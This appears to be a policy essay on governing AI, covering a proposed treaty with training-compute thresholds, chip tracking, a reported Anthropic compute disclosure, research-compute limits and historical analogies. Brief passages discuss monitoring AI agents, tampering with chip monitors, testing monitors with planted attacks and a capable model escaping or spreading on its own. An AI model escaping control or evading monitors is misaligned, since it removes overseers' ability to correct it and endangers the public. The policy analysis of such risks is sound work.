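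Chips are a much weaker chokepoint once a company has trained a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The best models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Governments can therefore control training somewhat as they control uranium, but finished models are harder to control because they can be copied and spread more like Phil Zimmermann's encryption program.

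### A treaty that limits training

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want governments to act before that point. They propose a treaty to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead it, and it would divide training runs by size:

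| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |

Governments would enforce the limits as follows:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find existing chips, and chip factories account for new ones.
2. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored data centre.
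3. Inspectors check that the chips there are running existing models or doing permitted training.
4. Each country bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or monitoring less effective. Officials interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.
5. Members restrict chip exports to countries outside the treaty and impose sanctions on violators. In extreme cases they disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

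The limit of 16 chips would let an owner do small experiments unsupervised but not quickly train a forbidden model. At the speed given above, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The treaty would be strict enough to stop anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. But people could keep using the models they have, and companies could still develop specialised AI such as self-driving cars. This makes the treaty easier to accept than the Baruch Plan, though the United States would still give up its technological lead.

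The ban on research is the hardest part to defend, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They include it because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone cut it to about a seventh. Without limits on research, developers could eventually train a dangerous model on ordinary computers.

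Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. They answer that superintelligence might otherwise leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is coming soon, because anyone who doubts it would see decades of surveillance in return for very little. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages.

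### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett warns that such a treaty may become impossible before governments want one. He describes fifteen developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily anyone could undo them:

| Can it be undone? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; a new approach to AI; a catastrophically dangerous model that someone trains, releases or allows to spread on its own |
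| Difficult | Too many untracked chips or chip factories; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world |
| Yes | Tampering with chip monitors; company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Estimates of how much more efficient training becomes each year range from 3 to 60 times. If a model takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today, then about four years from now at the slower rate, or just over a year from now at the faster one, an equally capable model would take 10²⁴.

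No one can yet prove that they have deleted every copy of an AI model. When South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs, inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with its production records. But companies routinely make many copies of a model during training, and an inspector cannot know whether somebody kept one.

Barnett therefore recommends modest steps now. Governments could locate existing chips, require new ones to report where they are, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power rather than buying it. They could also require AI companies to report their models' capabilities. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open while a technology's effects are unclear. Barnett says nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, an argument that could justify acting early against almost anything. But his proposals are modest enough to make sense even if his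 fears are exaggerated, and they would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down or make it safer.

He cites the US-Soviet START treaties as evidence that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections. The inspectors counted missiles and warheads, which are easier to verify than what a chip is calculating.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid progress in training methods. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

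This is a serious problem for California's law, which applies only above 10²⁶ FLOPs. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and help rich ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Lawmakers could address much of his objection by exempting companies that spend little on AI.

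The proposed treaty sets its limit a hundred times lower than California's, so it would probably still cover these models. But hidden chips would make it hard to enforce. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes 11,600 H100s, less than 0.1 percent of the world's 15 million or more. Even if inspectors found 99 percent of the world's chips, the rest would be enough for a dozen such projects. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on tracking chips. Another commenter inferred that a pause could not last as long as its supporters had hoped.

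Chips are still the best chokepoint governments have, though a weaker one than the treaty's designers assumed in 2025. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, but a third commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the strongest may have used more. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model, though about half of all notable models have no estimate. Many new methods also work best on a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but large ones four times as efficient. A secret project with few chips would gain less from such methods than the companies that discovered them.

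### Limiting research instead of single models

AI companies use only a small part of their computing for final training runs. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $56 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that pays for serving customers and running experiments.

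Some researchers would therefore limit the computing power that companies use for research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing power used to make models more capable from 66 to 20 percent and uses more to serve customers. Companies would log every task, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen say that a basic audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent.

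*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45, which gives a rough estimate of the effect. If research labour stayed the same, Dean and Larsen's cut would slow progress by about 42 percent, since (20 ÷ 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58. A company could offset this with 2.7 times as much research labour, which AI agents might supply. The agents also need chips, so an audit would have to count the chips they use for research.

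OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different limit in November, based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but listed several drawbacks. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without changing its text-prediction score. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical prediction scores but reached 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. If governments limited only the first stage, companies would put more effort into the second, which might make models less safe.

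### Differential technological development

A government can also change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective equipment developed sooner and biological weapons developed as late as possible.

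The idea appeals to people who partly accept technological determinism. Suppose a new cyberattack tool and a defence against it will both be invented eventually, whatever anyone does, with the tool expected in 2030 and the defence in 2032. If a government delays the tool by a year and brings the defence forward by a year, it removes the two years in which the tool would have existed without a defence, even though it prevents neither technology.

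Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as containment buildings do for reactors. Defensive technologies protect people from it. Substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal, do the same job with less risk.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence is enough for AI. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than protection against them, and attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defenders eventually win. This is a good argument against relying on protective technology alone, but it does not make protection less useful, particularly while no treaty exists.

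### What a solar-style policy for AI would buy

General-purpose AI already attracts plenty of private money, so the argument for solar subsidies, that early buyers made panels cheaper for everyone else, applies better to tools that protect people who don't buy them. For example, a company that repairs a flaw in free software used by thousands of hospitals can't charge each of them for the work. Other candidates for subsidy include programs that detect misbehaving AI agents and devices that can prove what a chip is doing. Barnett notes that these devices are still prototypes and need to be made able to withstand an attack by a government.

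The case for subsidising AI that assists workers instead of replacing them is weaker. An employer who replaces a clerk saves the wage but doesn't bear the full cost of the clerk's unemployment, so the market may produce too much replacement. But it is hard to tell which tools assist workers and which replace them. If a tool lets each clerk do twice as much, the employer can serve twice as many people or dismiss half the clerks.

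A levy on AI companies' computing costs could pay for these tools. It would be fairer than Germany's solar surcharge, because it would fall on the companies and their customers. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, nearly $40 billion a year, a 1 percent levy would raise about $400 million a year from that company alone.

Success would be harder to measure than it was for solar, where everyone could see the price per watt. A government could pay a fixed sum for every serious flaw repaired in widely used free software and lower the sum each year, as Germany did with its solar tariff. Independent judges would have to decide which flaws were serious, or companies would collect the money for trivial ones. Testers could evaluate programs that monitor AI agents by planting attacks and counting how many each program catches. If a program missed 40 of 100 attacks one year and 10 the next, it would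 be a quarter as likely to miss one, at least for attacks like those in the test.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that AI companies could publish: how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. The figures would show whether protective work was keeping up with AI development, provided outsiders could check them. A government would also have to ask what companies would have built anyway, since many of them already sell tools for finding software flaws.

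Even a successful policy would not restrain dangerous AI, just as cheap solar panels have not stopped people from burning fossil fuels. Some protective tools could also make things worse. A program that finds flaws helps attackers until someone fixes those flaws, and better monitoring might encourage companies to release models they would otherwise have withheld.

### Where the comparison breaks down

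AI now does a growing share of the research that improves it, which none of the six earlier technologies did. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Tadepalli reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but argues that the share is under half because the company also gave its researchers more computing power. Even at the lower share, AI may make several times as much progress as negotiators expect while they spend three years agreeing on a rule.

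AI is also much more general than the earlier technologies. A government can allow nuclear power and forbid nuclear weapons because they need different equipment and different levels of enrichment, whereas the same AI model can help a doctor, a student and a hacker. Regulators usually learn from accidents, as they did after Three Mile Island, but if a sufficiently capable model escaped, people might be unable to correct the mistake. The Hugging Face attack may be an accident regulators can learn from, serious enough to frighten people but small enough to recover from.

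Comparisons can mislead even when each fact is right, because the choice of case can determine the advice. Vermeer's study for the research organisation RAND compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Someone who starts with nuclear technology will want inspectors and control of materials. Encryption suggests that the technology will spread despite controls, the internet suggests light rules and shared technical standards, and genetic engineering suggests that scientists can agree on limits themselves. All four resemble AI in some way, so someone who already favours a policy can find a precedent for it.

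Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to think about AI. She finds the comparison useful despite the differences, because it helps people analyse rivalry between states, offers cautionary examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. These are good uses for an analogy, but they aren't evidence that a particular policy would work. Such evidence requires identifying what caused the earlier result and checking whether the same cause operates in AI. Uranium was controllable because it was scarce, hard to make and necessary. Chips meet all three conditions while a company is training a large model, but they no longer meet the third once the model exists and can run on a few chips.

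### One lesson from each case

By that test, the six cases differ in how much they can teach:

| Case | Lesson | Does it transfer to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Widespread disapproval can hold back a technology without a treaty | Poorly | Few people wanted a clone, but many people and companies want better AI |
| Solar panels | Patient public buying can bring forward a technology that the market neglects | Partly | It suits protective tools, but their success is harder to measure |
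| Nuclear power | Going without a technology can also kill people, and those deaths are easy to overlook | Well | A delay could postpone medical treatments, and nobody would know whose lives they would have saved |
| Solar geoengineering | Blocking small experiments leaves people less prepared for an emergency | Partly | Safety research needs capable models to study, but building them can be dangerous in itself |
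| Nuclear weapons | Control of a scarce material can limit how many countries get a technology, even if it can't stop the leaders | Partly | Chips are scarce, but better training methods make each one go further |
| Strong encryption | Controls on something people can copy mostly restrict those who obey the law | Well | A released model is a file, and no one can recall every copy |

The nuclear weapons lesson may soon apply less well to AI. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed would fall from 11,600 today to about 430 in three years. Governments would then have little more means of controlling AI than they had of controlling encryption.
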